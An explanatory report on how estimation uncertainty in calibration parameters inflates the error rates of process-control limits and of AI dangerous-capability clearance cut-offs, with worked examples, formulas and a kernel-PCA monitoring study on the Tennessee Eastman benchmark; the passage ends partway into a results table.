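# Calibration uncertainty in control limits and in dangerous-capability thresholds

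## Control limits, capability thresholds and the errors each can make

Statistical process control is a set of methods for watching a repeated process, such as filling bottles or running a chemical reactor, and noticing when something has gone wrong. Engineers compute a number, called the monitoring statistic, from new measurements and compare it with a control limit. A value beyond the limit sets off an alarm. Engineers estimate the limit from earlier measurements taken while the process ran normally. Because those measurements are noisy and limited in number, the limit has some error too.

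AI developers use a similar rule. Before releasing a new model, they test whether it could, for instance, help an amateur make a biological weapon, and they compare its score with a threshold they chose beforehand. If the score is low enough, the company treats the model as lacking the dangerous capability and does not add the safeguards that capability would require.

The suspicion that such rules may err more often than they should comes from process monitoring. In *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation*, Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2026) argued that control limits can be overconfident when engineers estimate a monitor's parameters from finite data and then treat them as fixed. Whether the same worry applies to AI models depends a good deal on which mistake the rule was meant to prevent.

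### A control chart for a bottling line

Suppose a machine fills bottles with 500 grams of juice. On a day when it runs well, an engineer weighs 25 bottles, and these weights are the reference data. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) uses the standard names for this stage and the later monitoring, Phase I and Phase II.

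Suppose the 25 weights average 500 g, with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical distance from the average) of 2 g. The engineer sets the control limits at the customary three standard deviations either side of the average, which gives 494 g and 506 g. From then on, the weight of each new bottle is the monitoring statistic. If a bottle weighs 506.5 g, the alarm sounds and the engineer looks for a cause.

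A control chart can signal a problem when there is no cause to find. If the weights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, each bottle from a healthy machine has a probability of 0.00135 of falling above the upper limit and 0.0027 of falling outside either limit. That is about one false alarm in 370 bottles. The 0.27% is the chart's nominal error rate, the rate its designer intends and states. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, part of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, treats a false-alarm risk of about two in a thousand as "purely arbitrary" and bases the choice on how much risk the managers will accept.

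But the figure of 0.27% is right only if the machine's true average is 500 g and its true standard deviation is 2 g, and 25 bottles cannot establish that. The average and the standard deviation are calibration parameters, quantities that someone estimates beforehand and that determine how the monitor behaves. (Statisticians use the term hyperparameter when such a quantity governs the structure or spread of a model.) After weighing the bottles, the engineer has a range of possible values, some more believable than others. A posterior distribution assigns a probability to each of these values, given what the engineer believed before and what the data have added. With almost no prior knowledge, 25 bottles and an estimate of 2 g leave a 95% probability that the true standard deviation lies between roughly 1.6 g and 2.8 g, which is a wide range.

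The engineer can put the single best estimate into the formula and get a plug-in limit of 506 g. Alternatively, the engineer can weight each value in the posterior by its probability and set the limit where the average chance of exceeding it is still 0.00135. This gives a propagated limit of about 506.8 g, so the 506.5 g bottle that set off the alarm would have passed.

### What "overconfident" and "systematic" mean

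In this report, a rule is overconfident when its actual error rate in use is higher than its nominal error rate.

Suppose a machine's true average is 500 g and its true standard deviation is 2 g. Two engineers each weigh their own sample of 25 bottles, and both get the average right. One estimates a standard deviation of 1.7 g and draws limits at 494.9 g and 505.1 g, so about 1.1% of bottles set off a false alarm when the machine is healthy. The other estimates 2.3 g and draws limits at 493.1 g and 506.9 g, which reduces false alarms to about 0.06%. Neither estimate is unusual for a sample of 25. The first chart is overconfident and the second is underconfident, meaning that it errs less often than its designer states. The two error rates still average about 0.57%, roughly double the nominal 0.27%.

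Overconfidence is systematic when the actual error rate, averaged over the calibrations that might have occurred, exceeds the nominal rate. Many individual calibrations may still have error rates at or below the nominal one, so a finding of systematic overconfidence does not show that any particular chart is overconfident. But someone who trusts the nominal rate across many charts will see more errors than it implies.

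An actual error rate can also exceed the nominal one because the assumed distribution is wrong, even if the estimates are accurate. NIST gives the example of a count that averages 0.8 per sample and follows a Poisson distribution, a lopsided distribution common for rare events. An upper limit set three standard deviations above the average is 3.48, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.009, about nine times the one in a thousand normally expected. More reference data would not fix this, because the error comes from assuming a bell curve.

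### Testing a model for a dangerous capability

A capability threshold is the level of real capability at which a model counts as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets one at the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Nobody can observe this ability directly without letting novices try it, so evaluators give the model stand-in tasks, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure. Each attempt is a trial, scored by a person or a program. Evaluators also work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and extra training to bring out the model's best performance, because a model that does badly when poorly prompted may still have the capability. The trials produce a score, and the developer clears the model if that score falls below a cut-off.

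Suppose a developer decides that a model is dangerous if it would succeed in at least half of all attempts at a certain kind of task. The capability threshold is then a true success rate of 50%. The developer runs 100 trials and counts 46 successes. The model's score is below the threshold, but its true success rate may not be, because the score is only an estimate and another 100 trials might well have produced 53 successes. The developer must therefore choose a cut-off for the score separately from the capability threshold.

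People use the word "threshold" for both a level of real ability and a level of test performance, so the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI uses "capability thresholds" for the real ability and "indicative thresholds" for preset levels of performance on its tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" and "alert thresholds". Google sets the alert thresholds to be reached somewhat earlier, to allow for progress between assessments. Both companies also weigh other evidence before they decide, but a simple rule with one cut-off has an error rate that can be calculated.

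*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes tolerance limits, which apply to the true value of a quantity, from acceptance limits, which apply to its measured value. For example, a regulation might set a tolerance limit of 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water, while the acceptance limit is the highest reading at which an inspector passes a sample. If the inspector uses the same number for both, a sample whose reading falls just inside the limit has a nearly 50% chance of breaking the regulation. The remedy is to set the acceptance limit some distance from the tolerance limit, leaving a gap called a guard band. The guide describes guard bands on either side of the tolerance limit, and for AI models the choice of side matters more than the width.

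### Which error the rule keeps rare

An engineer setting up a control chart assumes the process is working properly and wants strong evidence before stopping the line. The chart's stated error rate is therefore a rate of false alarms. If the engineer underestimates the uncertainty, the limits will be too close to the average and false alarms will be more frequent. These are annoying and sometimes expensive, but the error rarely leaves a faulty process undetected.

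A developer can build a rule for AI models on the opposite presumption, that the model is dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise. With 100 trials and a true success rate near 50%, the score varies between evaluations with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. To keep false clearances (declaring a model below a threshold that it has in fact reached) to 5%, the developer sets the cut-off at 41.8%, about 8 points below the capability threshold of 50%. Suppose the true standard deviation is 8 points, perhaps because the tasks resemble one another and 100 trials therefore provide less information than 100 independent ones would. A model exactly at the capability threshold then scores below the cut-off about 15% of the time. The developer has underestimated the variation, as the engineer did, but here the mistake produces false clearances.

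A safety rule can also work like a control chart if the developer presumes that the model is safe and flags it as dangerous only when its score is convincingly high. With the same 100 trials, this puts the cut-off at 58.2%. The rule limits false alarms, so a model just short of the capability threshold gets flagged only about 5% of the time. But because it doesn't limit missed detections, a model with a true success rate of 55%, which is dangerous by the developer's own definition, goes unflagged about 74% of the time.

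Police use a rule of this kind for speeding. OIML gives the example of a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit, police should write tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more. A driver who is really doing 104 km/h then avoids a ticket more than nine times in ten. This is a reasonable trade for a speeding fine, but much less clearly so for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

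Accounting for uncertainty does not always make a rule safer. If the developer with the flagging rule learns that the true variation is 8 points and corrects the cut-off, the cut-off rises to about 63%, and the model with a success rate of 55% now goes unflagged about 85% of the time. The same correction to the clearance rule lowers its cut-off to about 37% and brings false clearances back to 5%. It also causes more false alarms, since a model with a true success rate of 40%, which the developer would regard as harmless, is now not cleared about two times in three.

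US guidance on radiation surveys uses both presumptions. Under Scenario A, surveyors presume that a site or equipment is too radioactive to release. Under Scenario B, as the EPA Science Advisory Board (2025) describes it, they assume that radioactivity meets the release criteria until someone proves otherwise. According to EPA (2015), taking too few measurements leads surveyors to wrongly hold back clean material under Scenario A and to wrongly release material that fails the criterion under Scenario B. Similarly, under a flagging rule for AI models, a developer who tests less can more easily clear a dangerous model. With 25 trials instead of 100, the cut-off for the same false-alarm rate rises to about 66%, and a model with a true success rate of 65% goes unflagged more than half the time, compared with less than a tenth of the time with 100 trials.

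| Presumption behind the rule | Error the rule is meant to keep rare, and that understated uncertainty makes more common | Error the rule does not limit |
|---|---|---|
| All is well (control chart; flagging a model only on a high score) | False alarm | Missed fault, or false clearance |
| Danger until disproved (clearing a model only on a low score) | False clearance | False alarm |

The usual terms for these errors can be ambiguous. OIML gives "false positive" as another name for a false acceptance, which means passing a bad item, but people used to alarms would take it to mean an alarm when nothing is wrong. The terms "false clearance" and "false alarm" avoid this ambiguity.

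### The question in testable form

A false-clearance rate of 5% means that the rule clears 5% of the models that have reached the capability threshold, not that 5% of cleared models are dangerous. Suppose a rule clears 5% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones. If one candidate model in ten is dangerous, about one cleared model in 160 is dangerous. If half the candidates are dangerous, about one cleared model in 19 is. Calculating the share of cleared models that are dangerous therefore requires a guess about how common dangerous models are, and people disagree widely about that. The false-clearance rate doesn't depend on that guess, so it is the better rate to test.

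Suppose a model's true capability lies exactly at the capability threshold, and a developer clears any model that scores below a fixed cut-off. The developer repeats the whole evaluation many times, each time with new trials, a newly calibrated grader, a new selection of tasks and a new comparison group of people. The fixed cut-off is systematically overconfident if the share of repetitions that clear the model exceeds the nominal rate of false clearances. If the developer has stated no nominal rate, the rate calculated by treating every calibration parameter as exact can be used instead. A cut-off far enough below the capability threshold would keep the share within the nominal rate despite all this variation. Weak elicitation is harder to allow for, because it would lower the score in every repetition.

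## Why a limit built on estimated parameters errs more often than it states

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it completes a set of laboratory-planning tasks as often as human experts do. Nobody knows the experts' true success rate, so the developer estimates it from 100 expert attempts and then runs 100 trials of the model. The estimate is called the calibrated centre, and the developer sets a cut-off some distance below it. If the experts' true success rate is 50%, their score has a standard error (its standard deviation over repeated studies) of 5 percentage points. The score of a model that exactly matches the experts has the same standard error.

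The developer again wants to clear such a model only 5% of the time. With a known threshold of 50%, the cut-off was 1.645 standard errors (8.2 points) lower. Here the developer can only subtract the 8.2 points from the experts' observed score, which gives a plug-in limit. That margin allows for chance in the model's trials but not in the experts' attempts.

### How much the error rate rises

Let s_t be the standard error of the test score, s_c the standard error of the calibrated centre, and r = s_c²/s_t². Let α be the nominal error rate and z_α the point on the standard normal curve with probability α below it, so z_α is −1.645 when α is 5%.

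Take a model exactly at the capability threshold. Its score and the experts' score vary around the same true value, so the difference between them averages zero. The variances of independent errors add, which gives the difference a standard error of √(s_t² + s_c²), or s_t√(1 + r). The developer clears the model when its score is more than 1.645 s_t below the experts' score, and that distance is only 1.645/√(1 + r) standard errors of the difference. Averaged over the calibrations that might have occurred, the actual error rate is therefore

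Φ(z_α/√(1 + r)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With 100 attempts on each side, r is 1 and the developer clears the dangerous model about 12% of the time.

| r | Expert attempts per 100 model trials | Average actual rate, nominal 5% | Nominal 1% | Nominal 0.135% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 5% | 1% | 0.135% |
| 0.25 | 400 | 7.1% | 1.9% | 0.36% |
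| 1 | 100 | 12.2% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 25 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 31.0% | 24.2% | 18.3% |

As r grows, every column approaches 50%, because the experts' score depends so much on luck that the margin hardly matters and the model is about as likely to fall below the cut-off as above it. The error rate grows by a larger factor for stricter rules. At r = 1, a nominal rate of 5% is multiplied by about two and a half, while a nominal rate of 0.135%, which corresponds to a one-sided three-sigma limit, is multiplied by more than twelve.

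Under a plug-in rule, running more trials of the model raises the false-clearance rate. With 1,000 model trials and the same 100 expert attempts, s_t falls to 1.6 points, so the developer subtracts only 2.6 points from the experts' score, even though that score is still uncertain by 5 points. The ratio r is then 10, and the average false-clearance rate is 31%.

### Lucky and unlucky calibrations do not cancel out

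If the experts score 55%, one standard error too high, the cut-off is 46.8%, and a model with the same true ability as the experts falls below it 26% of the time. If they score 45%, the cut-off is 36.8%, and the same model falls below it only 0.4% of the time. The high score raises the error rate 21 percentage points above the intended 5%, while the low score reduces it by less than 5 points, because an error rate can't go below zero. The two rates average 13%.

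If the intended cut-off is below the true centre of the bell curve, raising it adds more to the false-clearance rate than lowering it by the same distance removes, because moving up crosses a taller part of the curve. A symmetric calibration error of any size therefore raises the rate on average. Convexity alone does not prove this for large errors, because the graph of the rate against the cut-off is convex (it bends upwards) only where the rate is below 50%.

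Calibration noise does not raise the average error rate when the nominal rate α is 50%, and it raises a rate near 50% only slightly. At r = 1, for example, a nominal 40% becomes 43%. A developer who uses the estimated capability threshold itself as the cut-off, with no guard band, has designed a rule with a 50% error rate.

A biased estimate can also hide the inflation. In the example, if the experts' score tends to come out 3.4 points too low, perhaps because they are tired or in a hurry, the cut-off is lower too and the average false-clearance rate returns to 5%. If the score tends to come out 3.4 points too high, the rate rises to about 25%. Scores that count whole successes have a smaller effect. The developer can't choose a cut-off with an error rate of exactly 5% and may round down to one with 4.4%, which leaves room for a little calibration error before the average passes 5%. Exact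 binomial tests account for this rounding.

The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent. If the experts and the model attempt the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so the difference between them varies less. At r = 1, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would remove the inflation.

### One calibration at a time

With symmetric estimation error, half of all calibrations produce an error rate below the nominal one. In the example with 100 attempts on each side, the median false-clearance rate is 5%, but the average is 12%. The rate is below 0.2% in a tenth of calibrations and above 36% in another tenth. The developer can't tell from the experts' score whether its own rate is low or high, because a score of 55% could come from experts whose true rate is 50% or 60%.

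Jiang and Yang describe estimated control limits as "random when estimated in Phase I and fixed at deployment". A developer who compares ten models with one set of expert attempts carries the same sampling error into all ten comparisons. If the experts happened to score 55%, each model at the capability threshold has a 26% chance of clearance, and testing more models does not average out the error.

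### Twenty bottles and a three-sigma limit

So far only the centre has been uncertain, but the engineer on the bottling line also has to estimate the standard deviation. Suppose she weighs 20 bottles and sets a single upper limit three estimated standard deviations above their average weight, for a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.00135.

We subtract the estimated average from a new bottle's weight and divide by the estimated standard deviation times √(1 + 1/20). If the weights are normal, the result follows Student's t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal curve because the divisor is an estimate. The bottle sets off an alarm when the result exceeds 3/√1.05, or about 2.93, which happens with a probability of about 0.0043. Across many such charts, a machine that is working properly therefore produces about 43 false alarms per 10,000 bottles, compared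 with a design rate of between 13 and 14.

Most of the excess error comes from estimating the standard deviation. If the engineer knew the standard deviation and estimated only the average, the error rate would be about 0.0017. If the engineer knew the average and had the same uncertainty about the standard deviation, it would be about 0.0037. This is because an error of 1 gram in the average moves the limit by 1 gram, but an error of 1 gram in the standard deviation moves it by 3 grams.

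Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, derived a formula of the same form as the one above for Shewhart charts that plot the averages of small samples. Shewhart charts are the ordinary control charts that Walter Shewhart introduced in the 1920s. Textbooks often recommended 20 to 30 reference samples of five measurements each. With 30 such samples, r is only about 0.07, somewhat more than half of it from the standard deviation, but the false-alarm rate for two-sided limits is 0.0038 instead of 0.0027.

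A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up each reading's deviation from the centre, so that a small but lasting shift eventually sets off an alarm. If the engineer has set the centre slightly too low, healthy readings add up in the same way. *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reports that errors in the estimated mean affect CUSUM charts much more than Shewhart charts, especially CUSUM charts tuned to find small shifts.

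### Run length can improve while the false-alarm rate gets worse

Engineers often judge a control chart by its run length, the number of points they plot until it signals. If the process is in control, its parameters are known and its readings are independent, each point has the same probability p of a false alarm, and the average run length is 1/p. For p = 0.0027, that is about 370 points.

Once the engineer has fixed the estimated limits, the same relation holds with that chart's own false-alarm probability in place of p. It does not hold between averages taken over many charts. Of the two engineers discussed earlier, who estimated standard deviations of 1.7 g and 2.3 g when the truth was 2 g, the first has a chart with many false alarms and an average run length of 93 bottles, and the second has a chart with an average run length of roughly 1,800. Their run lengths average about 940 bottles,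 far above the nominal 370, which looks excellent even though their average false-alarm rate was twice the nominal one.

If the two charts each run for 10,000 bottles, the managers will investigate about 114 false alarms between them instead of 54, and 108 of those will come from the first chart. The average run length does not show this because a chart that almost never signals has a very long run length, which raises the average.

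Quesenberry found the same divergence in simulations. With 30 reference samples of five, the false-alarm rate of 0.0038 would give an average run length of about 265 if the alarms were independent, but the simulated average was 403, with a standard deviation of 563. With only five reference samples, the average rose to 1,347 and the standard deviation to 9,173. All the points on a chart share one pair of estimated limits, so their alarms are not independent across calibrations. Many runs are very short and a few are extremely long.

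This makes the average run length a poor target for a correction. Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, considered a CUSUM chart with a threshold that would give an average run length of 100 if the process mean were known. When they estimated the mean from past observations, the run length averaged over both runs and calibrations rose above 100, so they had to make the charts more sensitive to bring it back down. They found that this adjustment "goes in the wrong direction", because it produces more charts with short run lengths.

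### How much reference data would be enough?

Engineers have long known about this problem. Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006) reviewed the literature in *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties* and noted that many evaluations of control charts still assumed known parameters, even though estimating them adds variability that affects performance. Collecting more reference data is the obvious remedy, but the recommended amount has grown each time researchers have asked for a stronger guarantee.

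Quesenberry's work led to a rule of thumb of 400/(n − 1) reference samples, where n is the number of measurements in each sample. For samples of five, this means 100 samples, or 500 measurements. For charts of individual measurements, Quesenberry recommended at least 300 measurements, although the simulated charts needed around 2,000 to behave essentially like charts with known limits. These figures are based on performance averaged over calibrations.

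In 2015 Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues examined how much the average run length varies from one user's chart to another's. They concluded that no realistic amount of reference data can make a user confident that a particular chart's average run length is close to the desired value. A chart using samples of five needed 1,200 reference samples, or 6,000 measurements, to meet their criterion.

*Effects of Standard Deviation Estimation on The X̄ Control Chart* (Jardim, Chakraborti and Epprecht, 2016) gives an exact formula for how the false-alarm rate varies between charts when the engineer knows the mean and estimates only the standard deviation. With 100 reference samples of five, one chart in twenty has a false-alarm rate above 0.0047, about 75% more than the nominal 0.0027. With 1,000 samples, one in twenty is still above 0.0032. By this formula, to be 90% confident that the rate is at most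 10% above nominal, an engineer needs over 2,000 samples, or more than 10,000 measurements.

How much reference data a chart needs depends on the performance the engineer requires. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) presents a chart for short production runs with a target average run length of 30, counted only up to the end of the production run. In simulations with 25 reference samples, the average run length ranged from roughly 24 to 31. The paper recommends at least 100 samples when users need a firm guarantee. Many factories would tolerate a shortfall of six points in 30, and the target is far less extreme than one false alarm in 370 points.

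### Two ways to repair the limit

If collecting thousands of measurements is impractical, the engineer or developer can move the limit to allow for the uncertainty. How far to move it depends on whether the aim is to restore the average error rate or to protect individual calibrations. According to Does and colleagues, both aims come from the statisticians Albers and Kallenberg, who called them the bias criterion and the exceedance probability criterion.

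A predictive limit brings the average false-clearance rate back to 5%. In the example with 100 expert attempts and 100 model trials, the difference between the scores has a standard error of s_t√2, so the developer uses that figure in place of s_t, the standard error of the model's score alone. This moves the cut-off from 1.645s_t to 2.33s_t below the experts' score, or from 8.2 to 11.6 points. A Bayesian analysis that starts with almost no knowledge of the experts' true rate gives the same cut-off, because averaging over the posterior distribution adds the same variance. In more complicated statistical models, where this average has no formula, statisticians can approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random values from the posterior.

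But a quarter of calibrations still have a false-clearance rate above 5%, and an average over many calibrations may not reassure a developer who will calibrate only once. A guaranteed-performance limit keeps the rate at or below 5% in a chosen share of calibrations. For a share of 90%, the developer subtracts an additional 1.28 standard errors of the experts' score, because the score is too high by more than that only one time in ten. The cut-off is then 1.645 + 1.28, or about 2.93, standard errors below the experts' score.

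| Limit at r = 1, nominal 5% | Distance below experts' score | Average false-clearance rate | Calibrations with a rate above 5% | Model with a true rate of 35% not cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 1.645 standard errors (8.2 points) | 12% | 50% | 17% |
| Predictive | 2.33 (11.6 points) | 5% | 25% | 32% |
| Guaranteed in 90% of calibrations | 2.93 (14.6 points) | 1.9% | 10% | 48% |

The last column shows how often the developer fails to clear a model whose true success rate is 15 points below the experts' rate, with the standard error kept at 5 points for simplicity. For a process monitor with the same r and nominal rate, the column gives the chance of missing a fault that shifts the reading by three standard errors. The repair therefore leads an engineer to miss more faults and a developer to raise more false alarms about harmless models.

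Even without a repair, calibration error makes the plug-in rule fail to clear the 35% model more often. It fails to do so 17% of the time, compared with 9% if the developer knew the experts' true rate. Jones, Champ and Rigdon, in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, found the same two problems in charts that plot a running average weighted towards recent readings. Estimation can make false alarms substantially more frequent and make the chart less sensitive to real changes.

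The chart based on 20 bottles needs a similar correction. A predictive upper limit is about 3.5 estimated standard deviations above the average, and a limit that guarantees the nominal false-alarm rate in 90% of calibrations is about 3.9. If a fault makes bottles heavier by four true standard deviations, the chance that a faulty bottle goes undetected is about 18% with the original three-sigma limit, about 33% with the predictive limit and about 45% with the limit with the 90% guarantee.

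For single readings, a guaranteed-performance limit is an endpoint of a tolerance interval, a range that contains at least a given share of a population with a given confidence. Exact formulas exist for some charts. Faraz's *An exact method for designing Shewhart and S2 control charts* gives simple ones for normal data, and *Shewhart control charts for dispersion adjusted for parameter estimation* gives exact limits for charts that monitor the spread of a process.

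Gandy and Kvaløy's method works for many kinds of chart, including those with no convenient formula. The engineer uses the bootstrap to create many artificial reference sets, either by simulating new data from the fitted model or by resampling the old data, and estimates the parameters again from each set. The engineer then calculates how far each estimated limit falls short of the limit that would have given the desired performance, and corrects the real limit by the shortfall that only 10% of the artificial sets exceed. According to Does and colleagues, separate bootstrap runs give different limits, so a user may need to average the limits from many runs.

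### Whether the cost is modest

Gandy and Kvaløy call the loss of detection speed modest, and Does and colleagues strongly recommend guaranteed-performance limits because these limits reduce false alarms with minimal effects on detection. This is fair for many control charts, where r is small. Jardim and colleagues calculated that with 30 reference samples of five, three-sigma limits reach the nominal average run length in only 48% of calibrations. Widening the limits to 3.28 sigma raises that share to 90%.

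Widening the limits delays detection by an amount that depends on the size of the fault. If the engineer's estimates happen to be exactly right, the average wait for an alarm rises from about 1.2 samples to 1.3 when a fault shifts the sample average by four standard errors, but from about 44 samples to 88 when the shift is only one standard error. A CUSUM chart would probably be better for an engineer worried about small shifts. Does and colleagues report that, once each type of chart has been adjusted for estimation, CUSUM charts are the fastest at detecting lasting shifts of almost all sizes.

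An engineer who misses a fault on one bottle also gets another chance on the next. A developer deciding whether to clear a model may run only one evaluation, so a harmless model that isn't cleared doesn't automatically get a second attempt. Also, r need not be small, and in the example with r = 1, moving from the plug-in limit to the guaranteed-performance limit makes the developer withhold clearance from the 35% model almost three times as often.

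More calibration data would protect against false clearances and also reduce false alarms, though expert time is expensive. With 400 expert attempts instead of 100, the predictive limit is 1.84 standard errors below the experts' score and the guaranteed-performance limit is 2.29 below it. The developer then fails to clear the 35% model about 15% of the time with the predictive limit, down from 32%, and about 26% of the time with the guaranteed-performance limit, down from 48%.

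### Monitors from 2026

Plug-in limits are still in use. *Sensor Monitoring Towards Industry 4.0* (Nascimento, Batista and colleagues, 2026) introduced a chart that follows many sensors at once by fitting a joint probability distribution to the reference data. The chart signals when a new set of readings is too improbable under the fitted distribution. The user can find the limit by drawing a large artificial sample from that distribution. A larger sample gives a more precise limit for the fitted distribution, but it can't correct errors in the fit, which depends on the original reference data.

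Ross (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes*, instead carries the uncertainty from the reference data through to the alarm. The method tracks the posterior probability that the process is currently healthy and sounds an alarm when this falls below a threshold. Ross points out that a threshold such as 50% does not by itself produce any particular false-alarm rate, so the threshold needs its own calibration.

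In one of Ross's experiments, the data are times between equipment failures. Ross generates a set of reference observations, forms the posterior for the failure rate, then draws a rate from it and simulates 200 healthy observations at that rate. After many repetitions, Ross picks the threshold that averages about one false-alarm episode per 200 observations. Like the predictive limit, this threshold controls an average over the possible calibrations. Ross also cites 2026 work by Wang and colleagues that combines Bayesian prediction with guaranteed performance.

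With 50 reference observations, the Bayesian monitor works well. At the chosen threshold of 0.485, it detects a fourfold rise in the failure rate after an average of 6.5 observations, with 0.44 false alarms per sequence. A standard chart that also doesn't need a known failure rate takes an average of 8.2 observations, with 0.62 false alarms per sequence. When the process recovers and then fails again, the Bayesian monitor is still faster than the standard chart but has more false alarms.

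With only five reference observations, the results depend heavily on prior knowledge. Ross tried a prior distribution centred on a failure rate of 15 when the true rate was 10. With 50 observations this hardly mattered, but with five the threshold fell to 0.035 and the average delay before detecting the first fault rose from about 7 observations to 17. With a very vague prior and five observations, calibration set the threshold to 0.005, the lowest available. The monitor then missed 19% of first faults and 11% of second ones, because almost any reading is compatible with healthy operation when so little is known about it.

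Under the same conditions, a clearance rule would clear almost no models. If the developer in the earlier example had only 10 expert attempts and half of them succeeded, a predictive limit would require the model to score below about 23%, compared with 42% under the plug-in rule. A model with a true success rate of 35% would nearly always fail to clear the predictive limit, even though it is well below the experts' level.

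## Fixed and propagated kernel parameters on a simulated chemical plant

The engineer on the bottling line estimated two numbers from one column of weights. A monitor for a chemical plant follows dozens of sensors at once, and its settings are harder to estimate and to picture. Duma and colleagues (2026), who raised the worry about overconfident limits, studied such a monitor on a simulated plant. When its charts accounted for uncertainty in the settings instead of treating them as exact, the average false-alarm rate fell from about 20% to 1% or less.

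By the earlier inflation formula, calibration noise could turn a nominal 1% into 20% only if r were between six and seven. The results for individual faults suggest a simpler explanation for much of the drop, which is that some of the original settings were bad.

### What a kernel monitor measures

Suppose the pressure in a reactor normally rises with its temperature. A reading can then be abnormal even when the pressure and temperature are each within their usual range, because the pressure is too high or too low for that temperature. Principal component analysis (PCA) catches such cases by finding the few combinations of sensors that account for most of the normal variation. It works best when the relationships between sensors are straight lines. Kernel PCA can also capture curved ones, because it uses the similarity between readings instead of the raw values.

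A kernel is the function that computes this similarity. Duma and colleagues used the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, y) = s_f² exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2ℓ²),

where x and y are two sets of sensor readings, ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them, s_f² sets the overall scale and ℓ is the lengthscale. The lengthscale determines how fast similarity fades with distance. Two readings one lengthscale apart have 61% of the maximum similarity, and two readings three lengthscales apart have about 1%.

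To build the monitor, an engineer computes the kernel for every pair of healthy reference readings and centres the resulting matrix. The leading eigenvectors of this matrix are the main patterns of normal variation, and each eigenvalue λ_h measures how much variation lies along pattern h. A new reading x gets a score t_h on each pattern the engineer keeps. The two monitoring statistics are

T² = Σ t_h² / λ_h

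SPE = k_c(x, x) − Σ t_h²,

where the sums run over the retained patterns and k_c is the centred kernel. T² measures how far the reading lies from the centre along the familiar patterns, relative to the normal spread. SPE, the squared prediction error, is the variation left over once those patterns have explained what they can. Each statistic has its own chart and its own upper limit.

In ordinary PCA, the T² and SPE charts catch different kinds of fault. Tan, Ottewill and Thornhill (2020), in *Monitoring Statistics and Tuning of Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, showed that this no longer holds with a squared exponential kernel. As a reading moves away from the healthy data, T² rises, then falls and levels off at a constant, so a severe fault can have an unremarkable T². SPE keeps rising unless the kernel is far too narrow, and Tan and colleagues recommend using it alone. Duma and colleagues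 keep both charts, so a low detection rate for T² may be partly due to the statistic itself.

The limits come from an earlier paper by the same group, *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Duma, Jorry and colleagues, 2025), since published in the *Journal of Process Control*. They set a warning limit two standard deviations above the average T² of healthy readings and an alarm limit three above it. They label these 95% and 99% limits and expect false alarms on 5% and 1% of healthy readings. If T² combines four independent, normally distributed scores, the actual rates are 4.7% and 1.4%, so the labels are fair approximations in that case.

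For SPE they fit a chi-squared distribution to the mean and variance of the healthy values. Tan and colleagues use a percentile of the healthy SPE values instead. They advise against chi-squared limits with this kernel because SPE levels off at a finite value, while a chi-squared variable has no upper bound. A kernel chart with a chi-squared limit can therefore miss its nominal false-alarm rate even when the lengthscale is exactly right.

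### From one lengthscale to a whole distribution

In the earlier paper, calibration ends when an optimiser has found good kernel parameters, which is where the 2026 study starts. The team trains a classifier to distinguish readings labelled healthy from those labelled faulty, while an optimiser adjusts the lengthscale, the overall scale and a noise parameter. Their main classifier uses Gaussian processes, which estimate the probability that a reading is faulty from the labels of similar readings. The fixed charts use only the optimiser's values.

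For the propagated charts, the team gives each parameter a log-normal prior centred on the optimiser's value. This keeps the parameter positive and treats doubling and halving it as equally large changes. The team combines the prior with the labelled readings to get a posterior, then uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw sets of parameters from it. For each draw, they build a complete kernel PCA model and compute T² and SPE for every reading. Each draw gives one version of each chart, and the team summarises these versions with a posterior mean and a band around it. The band is wide where the statistic depends heavily on which plausible kernel is used.

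The procedure accounts for uncertainty only in the kernel parameters. The eigenvectors, the eigenvalues and the averages behind the limits are also estimated from a finite set of healthy readings, but the procedure treats them as exact for any given kernel. It therefore omits the kind of uncertainty that tripled the false-alarm rate of the chart based on 20 bottles.

### Results on 21 faults

The test bed is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that James Downs and Ernest Vogel introduced in 1993 and researchers have used as a benchmark since. It has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper, and makes two products from four reactants. The data contain 52 variables, recorded every three minutes. In each test run, a fault starts after eight hours of normal operation, or 160 readings.

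*Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) sorts the 21 faults by type: faults 1 to 7 are sudden steps, 8 to 12 are random variations, 13 is a slow drift in the reaction, and 14, 15 and 21 are sticking valves. The types of faults 16 to 20 are unidentified.

The detection rate is the share of readings taken after the fault starts that set off an alarm. It can be low even for a good monitor. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the plant's control system can compensate for some disturbances so well that the process hardly changes.

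Duma and colleagues tried two versions of the kernel, one with a single lengthscale for all the variables and one with a separate lengthscale for each, which allows some sensors to have more influence than others.

| Average over 21 faults | False alarms, T² | False alarms, SPE | Detection, T² | Detection, SPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
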